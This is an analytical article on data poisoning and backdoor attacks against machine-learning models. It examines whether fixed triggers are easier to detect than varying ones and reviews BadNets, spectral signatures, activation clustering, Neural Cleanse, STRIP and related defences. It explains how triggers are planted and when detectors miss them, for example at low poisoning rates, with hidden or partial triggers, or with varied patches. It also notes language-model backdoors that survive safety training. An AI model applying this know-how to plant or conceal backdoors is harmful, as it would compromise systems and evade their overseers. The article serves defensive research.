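# Static and dynamic data poisoning, and when fixed patterns are easier to detect

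## What static and dynamic poisoning mean

Data poisoning is an attack that corrupts a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker changes some of the training examples or adds new ones, and the trained model then misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. Developers collect training data from web pages, public datasets, user uploads and outside vendors, so an attacker who can add or change data in any of these sources can poison a model without breaking into the developer's computers.

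Some researchers divide poisoning attacks into static ones, which the attacker fixes before training, and dynamic ones, which adapt. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that static attacks are easier to detect because they rely on fixed patterns. This sounds plausible, but the literature uses "static" for at least three different properties, and it isn't obvious that all of them affect detection.

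### How a model learns, and what poisoning changes

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its training set consists of inputs, such as emails, each paired with a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". For each pair, the training program runs the input through the model and computes a loss, which measures how far the output is from the label. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many of these steps, the developer deploys the model on emails that nobody has labelled. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the "label" is the next piece of the text, so developers can train on enormous amounts of scraped writing without labelling it.

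In this procedure, the loss falls when the output matches the label, even if the label is wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which deep networks fitted completely randomized labels with zero training error and then failed on new data.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use a toy learner that makes the arithmetic visible. It estimates the average of a stream of numbers. After each new number it applies the following rule (leaving out an optional term that pulls the estimate towards zero):

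new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new number

Here η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and a current estimate of 5, a poisoned value of 15 moves the estimate to 6. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters instead of one, but each training example still shifts them a little, and the attacker picks examples that shift them the wrong way.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. It distinguishes this from evasion, where the attacker changes the input to a trained model, and from model poisoning, where the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned.

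The crudest form of data poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels but not the inputs. For instance, an attacker might mark spam emails as legitimate so that the filter lets similar ones through. With two classes, 0 and 1, the attacker changes a label *y* to 1 − *y*. With more classes, in the simplest version, the attacker picks a wrong label at random.

A backdoor is subtler. It is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a face-recognition lock might work normally but open for any stranger wearing a certain pair of sunglasses. An attacker typically plants a backdoor by adding the trigger, here the sunglasses, to some training pictures and labelling those pictures as an authorized person, so that the model learns to associate the two. For text, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal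 Large Language Models* (2026) lists words, sentences and writing styles among the possible triggers. The model stays accurate on clean inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. Besides controlling some training data, the attacker must also control some inputs after deployment, because the backdoor works only when the trigger is present.

These categories overlap. Zhao and colleagues describe FLIP, an attack that implants a backdoor by changing only labels. Changing about 2% of the labels in a standard image dataset is enough for the attack to succeed almost every time.

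Developers have two main kinds of defence against poisoning at training time. Anomaly screening removes statistically unusual examples before or during training. One version compares representations, the vectors that a network computes for its inputs in a late hidden layer, and discards a picture labelled "cat" if its representation is far from those of the other cats. Robust training limits the effect of bad examples without having to identify each one. For example, a developer might train many models on separate slices of the data and let them vote, so that one bad example can affect only one model's vote. Other defences work on the finished model, for example by trying to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour.

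### The survey's claim

Zhao and colleagues classify attacks along seven dimensions, including the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and, last, "variability". In a static attack, the attacker injects the poison before training, and the modifications stay the same throughout the model's life. They classify most poisoning attacks as static, including label flipping and backdoors with a fixed pattern. Their standard example is BadNets, an early attack that stamped a small patch onto training images. In a dynamic attack, the strategy "evolves over time to enhance stealth and robustness". They write that static attacks' "reliance on fixed patterns makes them more susceptible to detection", and they name anomaly detection and robust training as the techniques that benefit.

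Zhao and colleagues don't support this claim with a citation or with detection rates comparing static and dynamic attacks. Their survey could not easily supply such rates, because they deliberately left out defences to concentrate on attacks. That is a reasonable choice for a catalogue of attacks, but the claim is about how well defences work, so it is best read as a hypothesis.

This hypothesis has some weaknesses. Label flipping, one of the two kinds of static attack that the survey names, needn't have a fixed pattern. If the attacker relabels emails at random, a screen has no repeated pattern to find, so something else must make label flipping detectable. Zhao and colleagues also cite a backdoor by Turner and colleagues as an example of a static attack, but earlier in the same survey they describe it as a refinement that evades detection, because its poisoned pictures keep labels that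 look right to a person (a "clean-label" attack). Robust training doesn't detect anything, and though it may well weaken a fixed pattern, that claim needs its own evidence, separate from any about detection.

The record of existing defences may also make fixed patterns seem easier to detect than they are. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and for triggers with fixed patterns. If defences do catch fixed triggers more often, that is partly because they were designed to. The poisoning rate also matters. Vassilev and colleagues report that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. We would therefore learn little about the effect of fixed patterns by comparing a conspicuous fixed poison with a sparse varying one.

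### Three uses of "static"

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, use the word for the trigger. They write a backdoored image as

backdoored image = *t* · *κ* + *x* · (1 − *κ*)

where *x* is the clean image, *t* the trigger, and *κ* a mask that equals 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. In a static backdoor, *t* and *κ* are the same every time: a white square, always in the top-left corner. In a dynamic one the pattern and the position vary from image to image.

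This definition doesn't depend on whether the poison changes over time. In the simplest of the three attacks that Salem and colleagues propose, the attacker puts a new random patch at a random spot on each image. The attacker only needs to add these patched images to someone else's training set, and afterward has nothing left to do except use the backdoor. In the two more elaborate attacks, a network that generates the triggers is trained alongside the target model, and in the main version the attacker runs the whole training process. Even then, the attacker doesn't revise the poison after release.

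Bose and colleagues use "static" to describe the attacker. A static attacker corrupts the data once, before the learning algorithm runs. A dynamic attacker watches the learner and chooses each new poisoned example based on what the learner has done so far. Suppose an attacker wants the estimate of their toy learner to land on exactly 7. If the attacker can see that the estimate is currently 6, it can supply 16, because 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 16 = 7. An attacker who chose all the numbers in advance would have to guess the current estimate.

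Bose and colleagues list backdoors separately in their comparison of attack types. A backdoor attacker can tamper with inputs to the deployed model but doesn't change strategy after observing how the model behaves. Random patches therefore don't make an attack dynamic in their sense, though they do for Salem and colleagues. Bose and colleagues also don't call an earlier model of poisoning dynamic, even though its poison is spread out over time, because the attacker chooses all of it at once.

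*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) uses "dynamic" in a third sense. Its "attacker" is a person who perturbs photographs of themselves before posting them, so that a company scraping the web ends up with a model that misidentifies them. In the static version, the company trains a model once on the poisoned pictures, and the user wins if the model misidentifies clean pictures of them. The dynamic version has many rounds, and either side may change strategy between them. "Dynamic" here describes the situation both parties are in. The individual poison can still be fixed, and a picture scraped in the first round stays the same in later rounds.

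The table applies the three uses to four simple backdoor attacks.

| Attack | Dynamic for Salem and colleagues? | Dynamic for Bose and colleagues? | Dynamic for Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, counting rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patch in every poisoned image, all added before training | No | No | No |
| Different random patch in each image, all added before training | Yes | No | No |
| Same patch, in batches on a schedule set in advance | No | No | Yes |
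| Same patch, in batches whose size the attacker sets after watching the model | No | Yes | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues define dynamic attacks roughly as Bose and colleagues do, as attacks that evolve over time, but most of their examples are dynamic in the sense of Salem and colleagues. Their two backdoor examples are the generated triggers of Salem and colleagues and a method by Nguyen and colleagues that computes a trigger from each input. In both, the triggers vary across inputs but don't adapt after deployment. Only their last example, PoisonRec, fits the definition. It targets recommender systems and uses reinforcement learning to refine the poison from the system's feedback. In their chapter on future work, Zhao and colleagues list poisons that "evolve alongside model updates" as something researchers have yet to explore properly, although their own definition of a dynamic attack already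 comes close to describing such poisons.

### What "persistent" can mean

The word "persistent" is also ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues write that static attacks often use "fixed persistent poisoning strategies", where "persistent" describes a pattern or plan that never changes. In the next paragraph they credit adaptive poisoning with increasing the persistence of attacks, but there they mean that the effect lasts longer, so both statements can be true.

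Radiya-Dixit and colleagues stress that once a company has scraped a perturbed photograph, the user can't alter that copy, and the company can train on it again years later with whatever methods it has by then.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) has the most careful definition of lasting effects. It counts a poison as persistent if the poison still influences the model after updates, retraining or attempts at mitigation, and it distinguishes between surviving a defence, surviving additional training and carrying over to a different task.

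A poison can persist in one way but not in another. Zhao and colleagues describe poisons that imitate a chosen target in the network's representations. The attacker never revises them, yet their effect gradually wears off if the victim retrains the model on new clean data. By contrast, Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors in some pre-trained language models that survive when a downstream user fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a special purpose) or puts it through additional safety training. Screening the fine-tuning data wouldn't help that user, because the poison was never in it. A perturbed photograph can also stay in a scraper's collection permanently but have no effect on a newer recognition model. It is clearer to say "fixed trigger", "poison that stays in the training set" or "effect that survives later training", whichever applies.

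### NIST's taxonomy does without the division

NIST's official taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, has no class called static or dynamic in its index of attacks, poisoning chapters or glossary. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. For conventional predictive models, their chapter on poisoning covers attacks that degrade the whole model, attacks on a few chosen inputs, backdoors and direct tampering with the model's parameters. In discussing backdoors, they call one of the attacks by Salem and colleagues "a dynamic backdoor attack", but here "dynamic" again describes the trigger, whose location changes. The March 2025 edition is the current one. NIST's publication page for it lists corrections from April and June 2025 but mentions no successor.

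The taxonomy does cover two related distinctions under other headings. Under attacker knowledge, it includes "adaptive" attacks, in which the attacker takes account of the defences in place. Zhao and colleagues use the same word for change over time, but an attacker can be adaptive in the taxonomy's sense with a single batch of poison prepared in advance. The taxonomy also records that attackers of a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service made their poison after the system's release, counting on its continual updates. Timing clearly mattered in those cases, whether or not the attackers were studying the system's responses.

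### Three questions in place of one division

Since "static" and "dynamic" each lump several properties together, it helps to ask about the properties one at a time.

1. Is the pattern the same in every poisoned example?
2. Did the attacker design the poison to pass a known defence?
3. Does the attacker react to the learner?

For backdoors, the first question is whether the trigger is fixed or varies in pattern or position from one input to the next. The survey's claim is mainly about this distinction. The argument for it is that if a thousand poisoned images share a white square, they may also share something in their representations, and a defender who finds one of them can use it to find the rest. Salem and colleagues make the same point, adding that a defender who obtains a single backdoored input can extract the trigger and retrain the model to ignore it. But clean data are also full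 of repeated features (most pictures of ships contain water), so repetition alone isn't an anomaly. Vassilev and colleagues report a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. A screen that catches fixed triggers must therefore rely on something more, such as the trigger being the strongest feature in the dataset.

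A poison is defence-aware if the attacker made or selected it to get past a particular defence, whether or not its trigger varies. For example, an attacker who knows which screen a developer uses can test candidate poisons against it and release only those that pass, all with the same trigger. Poisons with varying triggers can also be defence-aware. The trigger generator of Salem and colleagues allows an extra term in its loss function, which the attacker can tailor to a particular defence. If such an attack evades detection, it may be hard to tell whether the variation or the tailoring was responsible.

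From here on, "static" and "dynamic" refer only to the third question. Static poisoning means that the attacker chooses all the poisoned examples before training and never revises them, while dynamic poisoning means that the attacker chooses later examples after observing the learner. A dynamic attacker needs a system that keeps learning from new data and some way to see how it responds, so dynamic poisoning can't work against a model that its developer trains once and then freezes.

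In principle, any combination of answers is possible. Submitting a single batch of images with random patches is static poisoning with a varying trigger. An attacker who always uses the same patch but decides after each update how many more patched images to submit is doing dynamic poisoning with a fixed trigger. A screen tuned to repeated patterns might catch this attack sooner than the static one, contrary to the survey's prediction. The simplest combination is static poisoning with a fixed trigger, not designed to evade any particular defence. BadNets is the standard example, and the survey's claim is strongest for this kind of attack.

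## BadNets: why a repeated trigger stands out

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, first tried their attack on MNIST, a common test set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used two triggers in the bottom-right corner, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. That corner was dark in every clean image, so an ordinary digit couldn't set off the backdoor by accident. They chose training images at random and added copies with the trigger and a false label. In one version, they labelled triggered copies of one digit as another, such as 3 as 8, and tried all 90 such pairs. In another, they labelled every triggered digit as the next digit up.

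Their unpoisoned network classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. In the 90 single-pair attacks with the one-pixel trigger, poisoning raised the error rate on clean digits by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of the triggered digits received the false label. In the "next digit up" version, the attack worked on more than 99% of triggered digits, and the error rate on clean digits fell slightly. Gu and colleagues report that the attack succeeds even if triggered images make up only 10% of the training set, though that rate is high compared with later work.

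Gu and colleagues then used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and they labelled the poisoned stop signs "speed limit". The three resulting networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned network. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A poisoned network classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

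BadNets reports three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of its traffic-sign networks that were active only when the sticker was present. These neurons still responded to the sticker after retraining on Swedish signs, and the sticker cut accuracy on those signs from 74.9% to 61.6%. A defender can search a network for neurons dedicated to a single trigger like this.

In the original scenario, the attacker trains the whole model for a customer and can change the training settings as well as the data. The customer never sees the poisoned examples and can only examine the finished model, with methods such as Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Spectral signatures and activation clustering screen the training data, so they suit a developer who trains the model on data from someone else.

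### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reason that a network can only learn to classify a plane with a grey pixel as a bird if it gives that pixel a lot of weight. The representations of all the poisoned images should therefore contain the same strong signal. To find it, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
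2. Compute the representation *R*(*x*) of every example with a given label, and subtract their average, *R̄*.
3. Find the direction *u* along which the resulting vectors vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Give each example the score ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *u*)², its squared distance from the average along *u*.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects.
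6. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch on what remains.

A short derivation shows why a shared shift matters. Suppose that a share *e* of the examples in a class is poisoned, and that the poison shifts their representations by the same vector *v*. The average of the whole class then moves by *ev*. Relative to this new average, the clean examples lie at −*ev* and the poisoned ones at (1 − *e*)*v*, plus the ordinary variation that both groups have anyway. The extra variance along *v* is

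(1 − *e*) · *e*²|*v*|² + *e* · (1 − *e*)²|*v*|² = *e*(1 − *e*)|*v*|²

and directions perpendicular to *v* gain nothing. Tran and colleagues use the matrix form of this equation in their proof.

Suppose a class has 5,000 examples whose representations have 512 dimensions, with independent noise of variance 1 in each. If 5% of the examples are poisoned and |*v*| = 10, the poisoning adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75 to the variance along *v*, raising it from 1 to 5.75.

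But the defender doesn't know *v* and has to find it in a finite sample, where some directions vary more than others by chance. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) showed that when the number of dimensions *d* and the number of examples *n* are both large, and the noise has variance 1, extra variance in one direction produces a visible spike if it exceeds √(*d*/*n*). They proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data, but the same threshold holds for real-valued data. Here the threshold is √(512/5,000), or about 0.32, and the extra variance of 4.75 is almost fifteen times that.

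Once the defender has found *v*, separating the poisoned examples is easy, because the clean examples scatter around −0.5 along it and the poisoned ones around 9.5, with a standard deviation of 1. A cruder score, such as the length of each centred vector, would do much worse. The noise in 512 dimensions contributes about 512 to the squared length, give or take 32, while the shift adds only about 90. A cutoff halfway between the two groups would flag several hundred clean examples, more than the 250 poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of clean and poisoned representations also overlapped substantially in real data.

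The method can fail if too few examples are poisoned. With the same shift, the formula's extra variance falls to the threshold when only about 16 of the 5,000 examples carry the trigger. The method also depends on the shifts pointing the same way. If the 250 poisoned examples were split evenly among 20 unrelated directions, the variance in each direction would grow by only about 0.25. Varying triggers might therefore be harder to find, assuming they produce unrelated shifts.

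Tran and colleagues prove that deleting the top scorers is almost sure to remove the poison under a stricter condition, that |*v*|² is at least 6σ²/*e*. Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. With *e* = 5% and σ² = 1, |*v*|² must be at least 120, but it is only 100 in the example above, even though the groups are ten standard deviations apart. The threshold is this high because the proof allows for distributions with much heavier tails than the bell curve.

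Real representations also vary far more in some directions than in others. The variation from the poison therefore has to exceed the strongest natural variation in the class, which is larger than sampling noise. It did so in the two cases for which Tran and colleagues give details. Adding backdoored planes to the birds raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second-largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding backdoored cars to the cats raised the top value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second-largest only from 892 to 1,031.

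Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The trigger was either a single pixel or an X or L shape. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. In most runs, the screen removed all or all but a few of the poisoned images. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the poison. The screen deletes examples from every class because the defender doesn't know which one is poisoned. When the defender expects 250 poisoned images, it deletes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are unpoisoned. Accuracy on clean images nevertheless stayed between 92% and 93%.

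Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to test whether more natural variation would hide the poison. The method still left at most six poisoned images in any run. When they applied it directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect, so the trigger is an anomaly in the trained network's representations and not in the photographs themselves.

### Two clusters under one label

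*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also compares representations within each label, but sorts them into groups. Chen and colleagues argue that a poisoned network puts real speed-limit signs and stop signs with stickers into the same class for different reasons, and that this difference should be visible in the last hidden layer.

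The defender compresses each representation to ten numbers and runs a clustering algorithm called *k*-means with *k* = 2. The algorithm places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Clustering splits even a clean class in two, so the defender needs a second test to decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned. Size is the quickest clue. Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, while classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. However, two clean classes split 70 to 30, almost the same as a traffic-sign class with 30% poison. Chen and colleagues had more success with retraining. They trained a new network without one cluster, then used it to classify the examples in that cluster. Clean examples mostly kept their label, while poisoned ones mostly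 got the label of the class they came from. The ratio of examples that kept their label to examples assigned to another class was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, so the suggested cutoff of 1 leaves a wide margin.

On MNIST, with a BadNets trigger and 10% poison, the clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs, it made no mistakes with either 15% or 33% of the class poisoned. It was also perfect on text, where Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them as negative. The smaller cluster contained 479 reviews. A person checking it could find the trigger in an automatic summary of its vocabulary, which listed the signature along with "good" and "fun", words that would be unusual at the top of a list for negative reviews.

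BadNets examples are mislabelled as well as repetitive, so these results are weaker evidence about fixed triggers than they seem. Chen and colleagues suspect that the mislabelling matters a great deal. A stop sign with a sticker still resembles other stop signs, and the network must separate stop signs from speed limit signs anyway, so the poisoned examples end up near their original class. Mislabelling also affects spectral signatures, since the vector *v* includes the difference between planes and birds as well as the effect of the pixel. A batch of mislabelled planes without any trigger might also form a visible group.

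*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) keeps the trigger fixed but removes the other clues, since the poisoned images have plausible labels and don't contain the trigger. Its test of spectral signatures told the defender which class was poisoned and let the screen flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. The screen found none of the 100 for most pairs of classes and almost half in the best case, because the poisoned and clean representations weren't far enough apart.

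A visible trigger can also be too faint for clustering to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where poisoned and clean representations don't separate well. This is somewhat surprising, since Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors on the same dataset. A possible explanation is that the trigger shifts the representations enough to show up in the variance but not enough to determine how *k*-means splits the class.

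### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A customer who receives only a finished model can look for the trigger in the model's behaviour. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring how much of an image one has to overwrite to make the model give a particular label. Making the model label an arbitrary face as "person A" normally takes a large change, but a small sticker is enough if person A is the target of a backdoor.

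For each label, the defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, with values between 0 and 1, and applies them to clean images:

altered image = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

The search minimizes the classification loss for the chosen label plus λ times the sum of the mask's values. The first term favors a pattern that works on all images, the second favors a small one, and λ sets the balance. Running the search for every label gives one candidate trigger for each. The defender then computes an anomaly index for each candidate, which is the distance of its size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. If the median size is 100 and the median distance from it is 15, a candidate of size 16 has an index of 84/22.2, or about 3.8. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its candidate is smaller than the median and has an index above 2.

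They tested six infected models, four of which they had poisoned themselves with the BadNets method. These four recognized digits, traffic signs or faces. Their trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and 10% to 20% of their training data was poisoned. The other two were face-recognition models with backdoors from a different attack, which tailors the trigger to particular neurons. All six infected models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had an index below 2. The detection method identified the target label every time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in one face model and one label in another.

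This test assumes that one small pattern works on almost any input. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square in the traffic-sign model beyond 14 × 14 pixels, in 32 × 32 images, the target label no longer stood out. Infected labels also became hard to detect when there were more than eight among the 43, because small triggers were then no longer unusual. The triggers were still fixed in both cases. Wang and colleagues could still detect a complicated trigger, a square of randomly coloured pixels that was the same in every image, in all four models they tried.

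A defender who has found a trigger can use it to repair the model. Salem and colleagues argue that the defender can cut a fixed trigger out of one captured input, which may make searching for it unnecessary. They report no experiment on this, but Wang and colleagues ran what amounts to the relevant test. They took 10% of the clean training data (all of it for one small dataset), added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of these images without changing the labels, and trained the model for one more pass. They also did this with the attacker's original trigger and with no trigger. The table gives the attack success rates for the four BadNets models.

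| Model | Before repair | Clean images only | Reconstructed trigger | Original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 1.4% |

Further training on clean images barely affected the backdoor, while training with the original trigger nearly eliminated it. Accuracy fell most for traffic signs, from 96.5% to 92.9% with the reconstructed trigger and to 90.1% with the original. It rose slightly for the face models. So the argument by Salem and colleagues holds up well for a single fixed patch, provided that the defender has some clean data and realizes that the captured input is an attack.

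### Catching the trigger in use

To recognize such an input, *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each image that reaches the deployed model with many other images, one at a time. If a clean picture of an 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 and a 0, the model's predictions will vary a lot. If the picture has a trigger for the label 7, and the trigger survives the blending, the model keeps predicting 7.

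STRIP measures how spread out each prediction is by its entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability given to class *i*. It then averages the entropy over all the blends. The average is zero if the model is certain every time, and about 3.3 if it always gives ten classes equal probability. The defender measures this average for clean images in advance, chooses a cutoff, and rejects any input whose average falls below it.

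In their introductory example, Gao and colleagues poisoned 600 digits by adding a square in the bottom-right corner and labeling them 7. The resulting network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of triggered digits as 7. When they blended a triggered digit with 1,000 others, the network always predicted 7. In the full tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, they set the cutoff so that STRIP would wrongly reject 1% of clean inputs, and it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. They report no errors of either kind in some settings on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

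STRIP works with large triggers, which Neural Cleanse can miss. But it doesn't remove poison from the training data, and it can only catch an attack in progress. It also depends on the trigger working on any input, which a fixed trigger doesn't always do. An attacker could use the same sticker in every poisoned image but train the model to respond to it only on stop signs. Blending a stop sign with other pictures might then break the backdoor and make the predictions vary as they do for clean inputs. Wang and colleagues likewise say that such partial backdoors would be harder for the basic version of Neural Cleanse to detect.

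### Robust training against an easy feature

A fixed trigger is also easy to learn. A network needs to see many different birds to learn what they have in common, but the rule that a white square always goes with the label "bird" is very simple. During training, the loss therefore tends to fall sooner on poisoned examples than on clean ones.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) exploit this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. Early in training, they hold the loss near a set level, so that the loss on clean examples can't fall as low as the loss on poisoned ones, and then set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. Later they reverse the training step for these examples, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the label. In their tests on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned, this cut the success rate of BadNets from around 100% to a few per cent, with little or no loss of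 accuracy on clean images. The method works even though it isolates only a small share of the poisoned examples, because they all contain the same trigger.

Differentially private training is another kind of robust training. Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, designed it to keep models from leaking individual training records. At each step, the training program computes a separate gradient for each example, which is the direction of parameter change that alters that example's loss fastest. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise to the sum. A single poisoned example therefore can't move the model far, however extreme it is.

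This helps against a few unusual examples, but a repeated trigger can overcome it. Suppose a batch contains 25 poisoned examples, the length limit is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the 25 gradients all point the same way, their sum has a length of 25, which easily exceeds the noise. If they point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of only about √25 = 5. Differentially private training is meant to preserve whatever many examples have in common, including a trigger. The survey's claim that robust training works better against fixed patterns therefore fits Anti-Backdoor Learning, but the opposite seems more likely for differentially private training.

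The formal guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. In its simplest form, differential privacy ensures that changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718 and a smaller ε means stronger protection. For *k* examples, the factor is *e*^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples could make a backdoored model up to 2.7 times as likely. With 250, the limit is about 72 billion times, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful, although the method might still help in practice.

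Private training can reduce accuracy considerably. Abadi and colleagues reached 73% on CIFAR-10 with a rather weak privacy setting of ε = 8, compared with about 80% for their network without privacy. On MNIST, accuracy fell less, from 98.3% to 97%. They measured these drops without any attack, so a developer would lose accuracy even if nobody poisoned the data.

### Label flipping has no pattern to find

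Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, compared label flipping, which falsifies only the labels, with "optimal" attacks, which adjust the poisoned inputs step by step to do as much damage as possible to a simple linear classifier. The optimal attacks don't constrain the inputs to be realistic, so the inputs drift far from the genuine data and an outlier filter removes them. Flipped labels do less damage without a filter but are much harder for the filter to detect. Paudice and colleagues conclude that label flipping is the more harmful of the two once the developer screens the data. The filter catches the optimal poisons because of their extreme values, whether or not they repeat a pattern.

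A defender can look for flipped labels by comparing each label with those of similar examples. If an email is labelled "legitimate" but nine of the ten most similar emails are labelled "spam", the label is suspect. In *Label Sanitization*, a companion paper from the same year, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu propose relabelling such examples to match their neighbours. This should work well against random flips. Suppose all the emails in some neighbourhood are really spam and the attacker has flipped 10% of the labels at random. The chance that at least five of an email's ten nearest neighbours have false labels is about 1 in 600.

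Clean examples can also have different labels from their neighbours, especially near the boundary between two classes, so the filter will change some correct labels. And the calculation assumes that the attacker spreads out the flipped labels, since a cluster of poisoned examples can outnumber the clean ones nearby. But when the method works, it catches a static poison without relying on any repeated feature.

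### Tests and uses in 2025 and 2026

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses spectral signatures in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Like the 2018 method, it relies on the fact that a consistent trigger aligns the representations of the poisoned examples and creates a dominant direction among them.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the method for models that process code. All the attacks it covers reached a 100% success rate, even with only 1% of the data poisoned. Such low poisoning rates make spectral screening harder. If the shift stays the same and the poisoned share of a class falls from 5% to 1%, the extra variance falls to about a fifth.

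In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested a conspicuous patch on models that locate and classify military vehicles in photographs. Each photograph could contain several objects, so the training data couldn't be sorted by a single label per image. The researchers tried existing poison detectors and anomaly detectors from industrial inspection, and found both inadequate. This weakens the idea that a visible, recurring patch is easy to find. However, the attack worked only when the attacker poisoned a substantial part of the data, so the researchers questioned how practical it was.

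Their own detector did better. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, and compares slices of the original with the reconstruction. Slices with large errors suggest a patch. Liezenga and colleagues call the results promising, though their dataset was small and they say a proper evaluation will need larger ones. Because the detector doesn't rely on a patch being repeated, it could in principle flag a poisoned image whose patch appears nowhere else in the dataset.

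## Triggers that change from one input to the next

Most of the screens described so far rely on the same trigger appearing in many inputs. The obvious way to evade them is to use a different trigger for each input. Such attacks have beaten many screens, but later experiments suggest that varying the trigger was often not the main reason they succeeded.

### Random and generated patches

The simplest attack by Salem and colleagues, Random Backdoor, fills each patch with random pixel values and puts it at one of four positions. Their second attack, the Backdoor Generating Network (BaN), uses a small neural network to turn a list of random numbers into a patch. The attacker stamps these patches on clean images and adjusts both the generator and the classifier to lower the classifier's loss for the target label. This makes the patches easier to recognize and improves the classifier's ability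 to recognize them.

The procedure does not reward the generator for making varied patches. On MNIST, the patches looked almost alike until Salem and colleagues added a layer that randomly blanks part of the generator's output.

The third attack, conditional BaN (c-BaN), is for an attacker who wants triggers for several labels. In the first two attacks, the position of the patch determines the label, so each label needs its own region of the image. The c-BaN generator also takes the target label as input and produces different patches for different labels, so these patches can share positions.

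Salem and colleagues tested the attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that they sorted into eight classes. The attacks succeeded almost every time. With a trigger for every label, the CIFAR-10 networks classified 92.0% to 92.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 92.4% for an unpoisoned network. The attack still worked when the patch had 16 possible positions, but when it could go anywhere, both attack success and clean accuracy dropped significantly. On MNIST, c-BaN needed a poisoning rate of 30% to succeed every time.

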